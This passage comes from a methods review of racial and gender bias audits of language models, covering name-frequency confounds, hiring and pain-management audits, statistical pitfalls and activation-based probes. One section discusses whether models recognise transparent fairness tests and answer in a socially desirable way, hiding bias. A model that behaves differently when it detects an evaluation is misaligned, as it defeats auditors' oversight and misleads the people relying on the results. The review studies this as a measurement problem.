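It vanishes when the auditor compares names of similar frequency, because every common name scores 60 and every rare name scores 56.

The same imbalance can contaminate the difference between the two lists' average activations, known as a mean-difference vector. Suppose that the activation for each name is

**h** = **b** + *C***f** + *W***r**

Here **b** is what all the names share, **f** is the change that comes with being common, and **r** is the change that comes with being a white name. *C* is 1 for common names and 0 for rare ones, and *W* is 1 for white names and 0 for Black ones. The white average minus the Black average is then

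(0.8 − 0.3)**f** + **r** = 0.5**f** + **r**

If the model does not represent race, **r** is zero and the vector contains only frequency. A researcher who sorted the names by race might still call it a race vector.

Further tests could seem to confirm this label. A probe that classified every common name as white and every rare name as Black would be right about 15 of the 20 names. If the score rises in proportion to **f**, adding the vector to the activations for Black names would raise their scores by two points, the gap the researcher wanted to explain. The behavioural and internal audits would then agree, but both would wrongly attribute the gap to race.

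### Bias scores that measured frequency

Researchers have made this mistake with word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a single list of numbers. A popular test measures whether the embeddings of Black names are closer to those of unpleasant words than the embeddings of white names are. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) used 1.12 billion tweets to calculate scores on this test for 214 US metropolitan areas. Areas with higher scores also showed more implicit bias against Black people in a psychological test. The correlation was 0.23, and 0.22 after controlling for poverty, education, population and region.

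But when van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, the figure fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near one another, so rare names end up closer to unpleasant words. Black names appeared least often in tweets from areas where few Black people lived, so the score was mostly a noisy measure of how rare the names were.

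Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested a similar score on text that could not contain stereotypes. They randomly shuffled the words in the English Wikipedia, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its context. In embeddings trained on the shuffled text, common words still appeared to be associated with men. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in this text and "she" only 3.5 million times, and the researchers suggest that the score reflects this difference.

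Unlike these embeddings, activations in current language models depend on context, so the distortion could be larger or smaller. But a mean-difference vector can be distorted in the same way if the two lists of names differ in frequency.

### Can researchers tell race and spelling apart?

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) varied race and token count separately. For BERT, they chose 686 names, up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity (four groups), gender (two) and length (one, two or three tokens). They placed these names in millions of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should not affect the answer.

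They then recorded how often wrong answers containing a particular word misled the model. When the question was about Nichelle, for example, wrong answers containing "violent" misled it 3.28% of the time. These rates, for hundreds of words, made up each name's profile. If two groups of names had similar profiles, a simple method would sort names into the right group about 50% of the time.

Among single-token names, this method perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's, so token count cannot explain all the differences between racial groups. The method also separated most sets of names that came from the same group but differed in token count. RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other early models, gave similar but weaker results. However, An and Rudinger did not match names on frequency, so frequency could account for some of the difference between Black and white names with the same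 token count. Their method shows that the model responds differently to two groups, but not which one it treats worse.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of popularity from the effects of race, gender and age in small models that run on personal computers. (Their abstract mentions six models, but they report results for five.) They chose names from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. They gave the models two names at a time and asked which better fitted a sentence such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". They used 300,000 answers to estimate how each attribute changed the log-odds of a name being chosen. Positive numbers in the table mean the attribute made a name more likely to be chosen.

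| Model | Popular | Associated with white people | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.58 | 0.18 | −0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.27 | −0.02 | −0.58 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 0.11 | −0.79 |

All five models favoured popular names, though Llama barely did. Only three favoured names associated with white people. The order of the names mattered more than any of these attributes. The models were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second.

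Bhetwal and colleagues found that the names the models chose most often were no longer or shorter in tokens than the average name. But all the names were popular enough to make a top-500 list, so this is weak evidence about rare names. A model that fills a blank with a popular name may also be picking the likelier word rather than judging the person. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that how often names appear in text affected which résumés a set of models selected.

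### Names that recall someone famous

Two names can be equally common and split into the same number of tokens while only one is associated with a particular person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, studied this in GPT-2 and other models of its time. Given only the word "Donald", the largest GPT-2 model assigned a 71% probability to "Trump" as the next word. The probability was still 34% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald".

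These associations affected what the models wrote. Shwartz and colleagues generated 50 continuations for each name from prompts such as "Donald is a". In the medium-sized GPT-2, the average negativity score was 0.63 for Donald, compared with 0.35 across all the names. Some models' continuations for Virginia and Irma were unusually easy to recognise, probably because these are also the names of a state and a hurricane.

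Famous names also sometimes changed answers. When the researchers swapped the two names in a reading-comprehension question, one version of RoBERTa changed its answer 9.8% of the time on average, but 34.6% of the time when one of the names was Hillary. After training on a different task, the same model changed its answers only 2.5% of the time on average. The effect therefore depends heavily on training, and these old results are a poor guide to its size today.

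Famous names are especially a problem for audits that use only one or two names per group, because one famous name can dominate the result. Surnames may cause the same problem. For example, Washington is a useful signal that an applicant is Black, but it is also the name of a president, a state and a capital city.

### What can an auditor do?

The most direct remedy is matching, in which each Black name is paired with a white name of similar frequency and the same number of tokens. For their comparison of token counts within groups, Nayeem and Rafiei chose the pairs with the lowest values of

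|Δ log count| + 0.25 |Δ length| + 1.5 |Δ race share| + 1.5 |Δ gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

where Δ is the difference between the two names, and the shares are the proportions of people with the name who belong to the group in question. An auditor of race would match across racial groups instead, dropping the term for race and adding one for token count.

Matching names removes only the differences an auditor can measure. Few developers publish their training text, so auditors usually estimate how often a name appears in it from counts of voters or births. Names matched on frequency can still differ in their social class associations or famous namesakes.

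The groups may also barely overlap in name frequency and tokenization. With GPT-2's tokenizer, An and Rudinger found only 12 suitable single-token names for Black women and 8 for Hispanic women, but easily found 30 for white women. In the worked example, the comparison of rare names depends on only two white names. Matched names may be unrepresentative too, since most Black women's names are not single tokens.

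Reporting results separately for common and rare names is a simpler version of matching. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) does this to test whether models can infer ethnicity only from surnames they have memorised. The models' advantage over a standard statistical method was larger for common surnames but held at every level of frequency, which suggests that memorisation does not fully explain it.

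Regression uses all the names instead of only those that have a match. The auditor estimates

score = *a* + β × Black + γ × log(frequency) + δ × tokens + error

where "Black" is 1 for Black names and 0 for white ones, and β is the racial gap that remains after adjusting for frequency and token count. Where the groups barely overlap, however, the equation has to extrapolate. With few rare white names in the data, it estimates how such names would score from an assumed straight-line relationship. And if voter counts are a poor measure of frequency in the training text, β will absorb some of the effect of frequency.

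Rare-name controls add a third list, made up of white names as rare as the Black ones. In the worked example, the rare white names would score four points below the common white names and the same as the rare Black names, which would point to rarity as the cause. A study of Chilean surnames uses this kind of control. But rare white names have their own associations. Emilee may look like a misspelling, and other rare names may sound foreign or upper-class.

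A placebo contrast makes the same comparison between two sets of names from one group, as Tripathy and Buckmann do in their mortgage study. It shows how large a gap can arise from differences between individual names. But if the auditor splits the names at random, a placebo contrast can fail to reveal a frequency effect. Suppose the auditor divides the ten white names from the example into two sets of five. The two rare names land in the same set in four-ninths of the possible splits, which produces a gap of 1.6 points. In the rest, the gap is zero. The two-point gap between Black and white names is larger than either, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that it reflects race. To avoid this, the placebo sets need to differ in frequency as much as the real lists do.

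Using many names per group reduces the effect of any one unusual name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a hiring audit, uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender, so a single name like Donald would have little influence. But adding names doesn't remove a systematic difference between the groups. With a thousand names per group in the same proportions as in the example, the gap would still be two points, and the auditor would only be more confident in it.

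In an internal audit, the researcher can also calculate the mean-difference vector separately for common and rare names. If the two vectors point in much the same direction, a difference in name frequency between the lists is unlikely to be their source. In the worked example, both vectors would be zero. The check needs enough names in each category, and it doesn't rule out class as the source.

### Does rarity excuse the gap?

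A model can still be unfair even if its racial gap disappears among equally common names. Black applicants in the example still score two points lower on average, and someone who loses a job because their name is rare has lost it for a bad reason. An and Rudinger make this point about token count, arguing that even if it were the main cause of unequal treatment, discovering this would not settle the fairness problem, though it might suggest a technical fix.

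One can also argue against adjusting for frequency at all. Wolfe and Caliskan treat how often a group appears in text as part of what makes up race and gender in American culture. This fits Sen and Wasow's account of race as a bundle of elements. On this view, Black names are rare in training text partly because of whom people write about, so controlling for frequency removes part of the effect the audit is meant to measure, as holding perceived class fixed does. It can also narrow the audit to Black applicants with common names, who may be the least affected.

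Whether to adjust for name frequency and spelling depends on what the auditor wants to know. The unadjusted gap is the one applicants would face, and it is more relevant to disparate impact. The adjusted gap helps explain what causes the disparity and therefore what might fix it. If the cause is rarity, telling the model to ignore race may not reduce the gap, while hiding names would help everyone with a rare name, including white applicants.

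## What do name-swapping audits of language models find?

Recent audits mostly find racial gaps of a few percentage points or less, and these gaps favour Black applicants more often than white ones. Earlier audits disagreed more about the direction. The disagreement comes partly from real differences between models and partly from how researchers asked the question, how many names they used and how they handled random variation.

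### Early audits pointed in different directions

Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer someone for a bicycle. GPT-4 suggested $154 on average when the seller had a white name and $74 when the seller had a Black name. The gap nearly vanished when the prompt gave the make and model ($342 against $338), and it disappeared when the prompt also gave a valuation ($394 for both). For houses, however, more detail widened the gap. The suggested offers were similar for both groups when the prompt gave no information about the house, but they were about $27,000 higher for sellers with white names when it described the house and its location. Some answers explicitly assumed that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

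The paper concludes that the advice systematically disadvantages Black names, but its salary results are mixed. When the prompt gave only the job title, GPT-4 suggested about $1,300 more for software developers with Black names than for those with white names, and about $300 less for security guards.

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write emails telling job applicants the outcome of their applications, but did not tell the models what the outcome was. They used 300 first names and collected over 2 million emails. The gap in acceptance rates between the most and least successful of six racial and gender groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points across the models. In the comparison of all five models, Hispanic men's names were the least successful in only three, although An and colleagues describe them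 as uniformly the least successful. White names, averaged over men and women, had higher acceptance rates than Black names in only two models.

When Gaebler and colleagues audited eight models using real teaching applications, the models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones, by a fraction of a standard deviation. Salinas and colleagues had reported the opposite. Gaebler and colleagues also changed pronouns and titles to match each name, so the models could infer gender from those as well as from the name.

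### How has the gap changed since 2023?

The résumé audit by Gao and colleagues covers models with the widest range of release dates. It uses 24,024 pairs of Black and white names for each of fourteen models. The table gives gaps in percentage points, and positive gaps favour white or male names.

| Model | Released | "Yes" answers | Racial gap (95% interval) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 |
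| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 |
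| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
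| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

Only the oldest model favoured white names. Nine of the other thirteen favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, or seven after correcting for testing fourteen models. Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training developers use to shape a model's behaviour first reversed a bias learned from ordinary text and then moved models closer to neutral.

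The evidence for a trend over time is weaker than it may appear from the table. The audit includes only one model from 2023, and the gaps since then have not shrunk steadily. GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The gaps for two Llama models released four months apart differ by almost three points, so size or training may matter as much as age.

The teaching audit also included GPT-3.5, which rated minority applicants higher than white ones. The two audits may have used different versions of it, but model generation alone can't explain why their results disagree.

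### Does the format decide the direction?

One possible explanation is that some auditors ask for a rating of each application and others ask for a comparison. Lukk (2026) tested this in *FairFund-Bench* with 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. Fourteen models rated requests from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

When rating requests one at a time, the models gave claimants with Black names 0.09 points more than those with white names. Hispanic and Asian names also had small advantages. But in the rankings, Asian names came 0.067 places behind white names, and there was no clear difference between Black and white names. The same models could therefore appear to favour or penalise a minority group depending on the task.

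Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using 40 full names, and planned 36 comparisons in advance, one for each combination of three domains, four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female) and three formats. With 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the 36 differences was statistically significant.

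In hiring, Black names still received slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points, but the rankings showed no penalty. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's own requests on their five models, both effects pointed in the same direction as in Lukk's results, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Their rankings also allowed ties, unlike those in earlier side-by-side audits. Part of the original reversal may have arisen because models that couldn't declare a tie had to use something to separate identical applications.

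A candidate's position in the list can easily create an apparent demographic gap. Vohra and Ravikiran measured an advantage of 0.11 places for the candidate listed first. If an auditor listed a Black candidate first half the time and a Hispanic candidate first the other half, Black candidates would gain 0.055 places over white ones from position alone, nearly as much as the penalty Lukk found for Asian names. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by putting each group in each position equally often.

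The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. In the audit of hiring emails, Mistral-7B accepted white men and white women at similar rates (76.5% and 77.3%) when the prompt did not mention their qualifications, but at 52.8% and 42.9% when it described the applicant as "somewhat qualified". By contrast, the results of the teaching audit changed little across four rewordings. The setting may matter too, since Morla and colleagues cite research in which hiring bias appeared once the prompt included realistic context.

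Differences between applications can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. After Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names 3.43. But in this smaller test, the Black names were on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new wording disappeared.

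### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

An audit is easy to recognise when it presents several applications that are identical except for the name. Lukk compared this transparent design with a disguised one, in which the requests within a prompt also differed in content. Across all prompts, each group's names appeared equally often with each request, so Lukk could still estimate the effect of the names.

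The median model divided the money equally every time in the transparent version, but in only 2% of prompts that varied race in the disguised version. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 out of $10,000. Lukk suggests that models may recognise a transparent test and respond in a socially desirable way, so that such tests understate bias.

Equal division may also be the right answer, as Lukk acknowledges, because the claimants' needs are identical. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by giving models applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied these candidates every time, just as they tied candidates who differed only in the race their names suggested. The models also described the hobby and neighbourhood comparisons as tests of fairness or bias as often as the racial ones. Since identical content and recognition of a test always occurred together, this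 experiment can't show which caused the ties.

Asking a model whether it has recognised a test is also unreliable. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five possible answers, models chose it for 70% of the disguised racial comparisons, but also for 74% of the placebo comparisons, in which all the names came from the same group. When they had to describe the purpose in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised racial comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, and none of the prompts with a single application. The last result makes recognition a less likely explanation for what Gao and colleagues and other audits that show one applicant at a time have found, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

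### How much do answers vary on their own?

Auditors can judge whether changing the name matters only if they know the noise floor, which is the share of answers that differ when a model receives the same prompt again.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had four small models assess six patients with acute pain. Each patient had a name suggesting one of four racial groups and one of two sexes. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The researchers ran each prompt with several seeds, which are numbers that fix a model's random choices.

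| Ministral-3, patients identified by name | Pairs with different decisions about a strong opioid |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, different seed (noise floor) | 16.0% |
| White man against another patient, same seed | 8.6% |
| White man against another patient, different seed | 18.9% |

The fair comparison is between 16.0% and 18.9%, because sharing a seed removes some of the randomness. Comparing the first two rows instead could make changing the patient seem to matter less than asking again. For this decision, the other three models also came close to their noise floors when the seeds differed.

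Even a fair comparison of this kind can miss a bias. Suppose a model recommends a strong opioid to white patients 50% of the time and to Black patients 40% of the time. Two independent answers about white patients will differ half the time:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

An answer about a white patient and an answer about a Black patient will also differ half the time:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

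The rate of changed answers is the same as noise alone would produce, even though the average gap is ten points. An auditor therefore has to report both the rate and the average gap.

The opposite mistake is to treat noise as bias. Morla and colleagues originally compared the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. But six random numbers tend to be more spread out than two. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected ratio is about 2.25 even with no disparity. After correcting the comparison, they found only a small effect in some hiring tests, in which white men's names scored lowest.

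Lukk's dollar figures may have a related problem. They average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The amounts vary much more in disguised prompts because the requests differ, so some of the rise from $36 to $121 could be noise.

### No difference detected, or a difference excluded?

An audit that finds no significant gap may simply be too small to detect one. Excluding a gap requires an equivalence test, which starts with a margin *m*, the smallest gap that would matter. If the estimated gap is *g* and its standard error is SE, the usual test asks whether zero lies within

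*g* ± 1.96 × SE

An equivalence test instead asks whether the whole of the interval

*g* ± 1.645 × SE

lies between −*m* and *m*. The interval is narrower because the test consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. If the interval fits within the margin, the auditor can exclude a gap of size *m* or larger.

The table shows how this works in the two audits. For the pain audit, it gives the largest of many differences between patient groups and the smallest margin that would cover them all.

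| Outcome | Estimated gap | Chosen margin | Smallest margin the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring rating, 1–5 (Vohra and Ravikiran) | 0.047 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Hiring rank, original sample | 0.03 | 0.067 | 0.174 |
| Hiring rank, enlarged sample | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.052 |
| Pain severity, 0–10 (Young and Matthews) | 0.17 | 1 | 0.253 |
| Offered an opioid | 10.3 points | 10 points | 16.3 points |
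| Offered the high dose | 9.7 points | 10 points | 15.7 points |

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results. In their original ranking sample, they detected no gap but couldn't rule out one as large as Lukk's. They ruled it out after adding 3,000 prompts. They didn't add prompts for lending or triage, where a ranking gap of that size remains possible. The ranking margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian names, but the test compares Black and white names, so the result doesn't settle whether models rank Asian applicants lower.

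In the yes-or-no version of the hiring test, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval that extended no further than 0.5 points in either direction. The average gap of 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers is well outside this interval. But the result is an average over five models and twelve applications, so it doesn't rule out a larger gap in another model or kind of job.

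The second part of the pain audit used the six original cases and 50 cases written by a clinician. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including versions with and without step-by-step reasoning. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. Before that correction, six were significant within individual models. In all six, the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often, and the prompt stated the patient's race outright instead of suggesting it with a name.

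The evidence against a gap in pain ratings is strong. Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point because it is half the change that patients with chronic pain tend to find meaningful, and nearly all the differences were within a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is much weaker, because the first part of the audit used only six cases and could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The paper cites a study of emergency patients in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A model could have reproduced a gap of that size without the first part of the audit detecting it.

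A prompt can also hide bias by leaving the model nothing to judge. In a pilot of the pain audit, the prompts included patients' ratings of their own pain, and two of the four models copied those ratings every time. Something similar happened when Salinas and colleagues gave GPT-4 the value of a bicycle. Equal answers in these cases reveal little about what the model would do with less information.

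The choice of model affected the dose offered far more than the patient's identity did. The share of responses offering white men the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Running the same Gemma model through a different service, at higher numerical precision, raised the share by about 25 percentage points. An audit of one setup is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both use the same model.

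Even if an audit rules out a gap between names, the model may still be biased in other ways. In the teaching audit, models could often infer race and gender even after the researchers removed names and pronouns, so a model could ignore names and still respond to race.

### Why can't more prompts replace more names?

The first part of the pain audit used two names for each group. One model, gemma3, appeared to rate almost everyone's pain slightly higher than white men's, mostly because of one name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than those for Todd Walsh, the other white man. If the audit had used only Greg Baker for white men, the effect of this one unusual name would have looked like a bias in favour of seven groups.

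Asking about Greg Baker thousands more times would only measure the response to that name more precisely. Suppose an auditor uses *k* names per group and collects *n* answers for each name. If the names' true average scores vary within each group with standard deviation σ, and single answers vary around those averages with standard deviation τ, the standard error of the gap between two groups is

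SE = √(2σ²/*k* + 2τ²/(*kn*))

More answers per name shrink only the second term. With unlimited answers, the standard error is still σ × √(2/*k*). If names vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and single answers with one of 10 points, the standard errors are:

| Names per group | 2,000 answers per group | 20,000 answers per group | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
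| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

An audit that collects 2,000 answers using forty names is much more informative than one that collects 20,000 answers using two. With two names per group, even a measured gap of 3.5 points could easily come from the choice of names.

The same formula gives the number of names an audit needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap *G*, the standard error must be no larger than about *G*/2.8. With plenty of answers per name, this requires

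*k* = 2 × (2.8σ/*G*)²

If σ is 2 points, an auditor needs 16 names per group to detect a two-point gap and 63 to detect a one-point gap. These numbers apply when the auditor wants to draw conclusions about Black and white names in general. An auditor who only wants to know how a model treats Greg Baker and Jamal Washington can ignore the variation between names.

Variation between names could also affect the résumé audit of fourteen models, whose confidence intervals allow for variation between job postings but not between names. If each list had twenty names, varying with a standard deviation of one point, the names alone would contribute a standard error of 0.32 points, about twice the standard error implied by the published interval for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points would still be clear, but GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.61 points would not.

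The real variation may be smaller than in these examples. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated that it was only 0.004 standard deviations of the outcome, and leaving out any one name barely changed their results. If other models were this consistent, a few names per group would be enough. But they tested five large recent models, with five names for each combination of race and gender. Gemma3's response to Greg Baker suggests that smaller models may be less consistent. An auditor can check by comparing names within the same group before deciding how many to use.

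## How is race or gender read from a model's activations?

The simplest internal audits compare a model's activations for different groups of names, without changing anything inside the model. Their methods come from work on word embeddings.

### Association tests on word embeddings

Researchers usually compare two lists of numbers, or vectors, by the angle between them. The cosine similarity of **u** and **v** is

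cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|)

where **u** · **v** is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |**u**| is the length of **u**. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used cosines to imitate the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words from different categories. For each name *w*, their test calculates

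*s*(*w*) = average cos(**w**, pleasant words) − average cos(**w**, unpleasant words)

The effect size is then

(average *s* for white names − average *s* for Black names) / standard deviation of *s* across all the names

Some of the names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. White names were closer to pleasant words than Black names were, as in psychologists' tests on people. The same method works for gender. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) describes a test in which men's names such as Greg were more closely associated with words like "executive", and women's names such as Donna with words like "home".

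A large effect size doesn't require a large difference in cosines. If *s* averages 0.03 for white names and 0.01 for Black names, with a standard deviation of 0.0125, the effect size is 1.6, even though both averages are close to zero. The effect size also measures only the difference between the groups. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), names from both groups were closer to positive than to negative emotion words, but the gap was larger for white names. Such scores can also reflect how rare the names are, as the study of tweets found.

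### Finding biases without choosing the groups first

An association test can only find biases that someone thought to test for. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm to choose both the groups of names and the words. They started with first names from US Social Security records and removed those with other common meanings, such as May and Virginia. The algorithm grouped the remaining names into 12 clusters by the similarity of their embeddings, and sorted 30,000 common words into 64 topics, such as food or occupations. Within each topic, it picked the three words most closely associated with each group of names.

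A search for the strongest associations will find some even in random data. To see how strong these would be, Swinger and colleagues randomly rotated the name embeddings 10,000 times, which preserved the names' positions relative to one another but scrambled their relationship to the words. They repeated the search after each rotation and kept only associations stronger than expected from the rotated data.

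In embeddings trained on Google News, 235 associations passed this test. The algorithm linked a group of names that included Marquisha and Latisha to "civil rights" and "poverty stricken", and a mostly male group that included Dashaun and Demetrius to "aggravated robbery". It also found a group of Israeli names, which a researcher in the United States might not have thought to test. Crowd workers then matched the words to the groups according to society's stereotypes. They had about eight groups to choose from on average, and their most common choice agreed with the algorithm 65% of the time across three sets of embeddings.

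The groups were racially mixed. By the researchers' estimates, the group containing Marquisha was 48% Black, and the one linked to robbery was 59% white. The algorithm produced no group of Asian American first names, even when it made many more groups, but it did produce one from surnames.

Researchers can also search for unexpected biases using only a model's outputs. An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, used An and Rudinger's method to do this, recording which words in wrong answers misled a model. "Dead" and "violent" misled BERT more often when the person in the question had a Black woman's name, and "outgoing" and "funny" did so more often when the person had a white woman's name. Most of the differences were in the same direction as the stereotypes people reported in a survey.

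### Where should a researcher look in a language model?

A language model's activations for a name change with the sentence and from layer to layer, so the model has no single vector for that name. The researcher has to choose the names, the prompt, the token and the layer.

Researchers usually take names from birth records and surveys, but they can also select names by their embeddings. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) began with the 1,000 most common names in each racial or ethnic category of a voter dataset. The researchers averaged the embeddings of phrases such as "Black American community" to get a reference vector for each group. They scored each name by its cosine similarity to its own group's vector minus its highest cosine similarity to any other group's, and kept the top 20 men's and 20 women's names per group. A model is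 more likely to recognise names selected this way in a behavioural audit, which is how the study used them. In an internal audit, this method would be partly circular, because the researcher would have chosen the names for the differences in their embeddings.

The prompt should be identical for every name. Wolfe and Caliskan, for example, used "This person's name is" followed by the name. A short neutral sentence isolates the name, while a full job application shows what the model represents in the situation being audited.

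If a name splits into several tokens, the last one is a natural place to measure the activation, because in models like Gemma it is the only one of those tokens whose activation can combine information from the whole name. Some researchers instead average the activations of all the name's tokens, which includes activations that reflect only part of the name.

To study what reaches the answer, researchers usually record the final token of the prompt. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this for conversations that ended with a request for film recommendations. Some conversations hinted at the user's race, gender or age, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa, while matched ones did not. For each pair, they calculated

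Δ**A** = **A**(with the cue) − **A**(without the cue)

where **A** is the activation at the final token. They divided the length of Δ**A** by the length of the activation for the request alone, because activations are larger in some layers than in others. An auditor can make the same comparison between two applications that differ only in the name. Subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what the applications have in common.

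The choice of layer also matters. Wolfe and Caliskan scored ordinary words for pleasantness at every layer and used the layer where the scores best matched people's ratings, which was layer 9 of 12 in BERT (correlation 0.88) and layer 7 of 12 in GPT-2 (0.86). The top layer of a model like GPT-2 is poorly suited to studying a name because the activation there mostly concerns the next word.

Results can also differ between models. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) applied association tests to several early language models. For men's and women's names paired with pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect sizes ranged from −1.31 to +0.83. A researcher who tries many models, layers and tokens but reports only the largest difference will exaggerate the bias.

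### Mean differences, projections and probes

Once the researcher has an activation **h** for each name, the simplest comparison is the mean-difference vector,

**d** = average **h** for white names − average **h** for Black names

To see where a particular name falls along this direction, the researcher calculates its projection,

*p* = **h** · **d** / |**d**|

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 3) for white names and (1, −1) for Black names. Then **d** is (3, 4), with length 5. The white average projects to 4.8 and the Black average to −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3. A new name with the activation (2, 1) projects to (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2, which is below the midpoint and so slightly closer to the Black average.

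The mean difference takes no account of how much names vary within each group. A number that differs greatly between the averages may also vary so much among names that it says little about any one of them. A linear probe learns how much weight to give each number by trying to classify the names correctly. For two groups, the probability it assigns to "Black" is

P(Black | **h**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

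where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. With more than two groups, the probe calculates a score for each group and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Probes often classify better than mean differences do, but they can rely on tiny regularities, so a probe that reaches 95% accuracy does not show that race makes up a large part of the activation. The mean difference measures the size of the average gap between groups, in the units of the activations.

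### How closely do activations follow real gender statistics?

The most detailed study of names, *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025), concerns gender. It examined 470 first names in four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. About a quarter of the names are ambiguous, in that each gender accounts for at least 10% of their use.

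The researchers built a gender direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", rather than by comparing men's and women's names. They left out the pair Mary and John, which earlier researchers had used, so no first name influenced the direction. They averaged each word's activations over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences, subtracted the midpoint of each pair, and used the direction along which the results varied most as the gender direction. It accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation, depending on the model.

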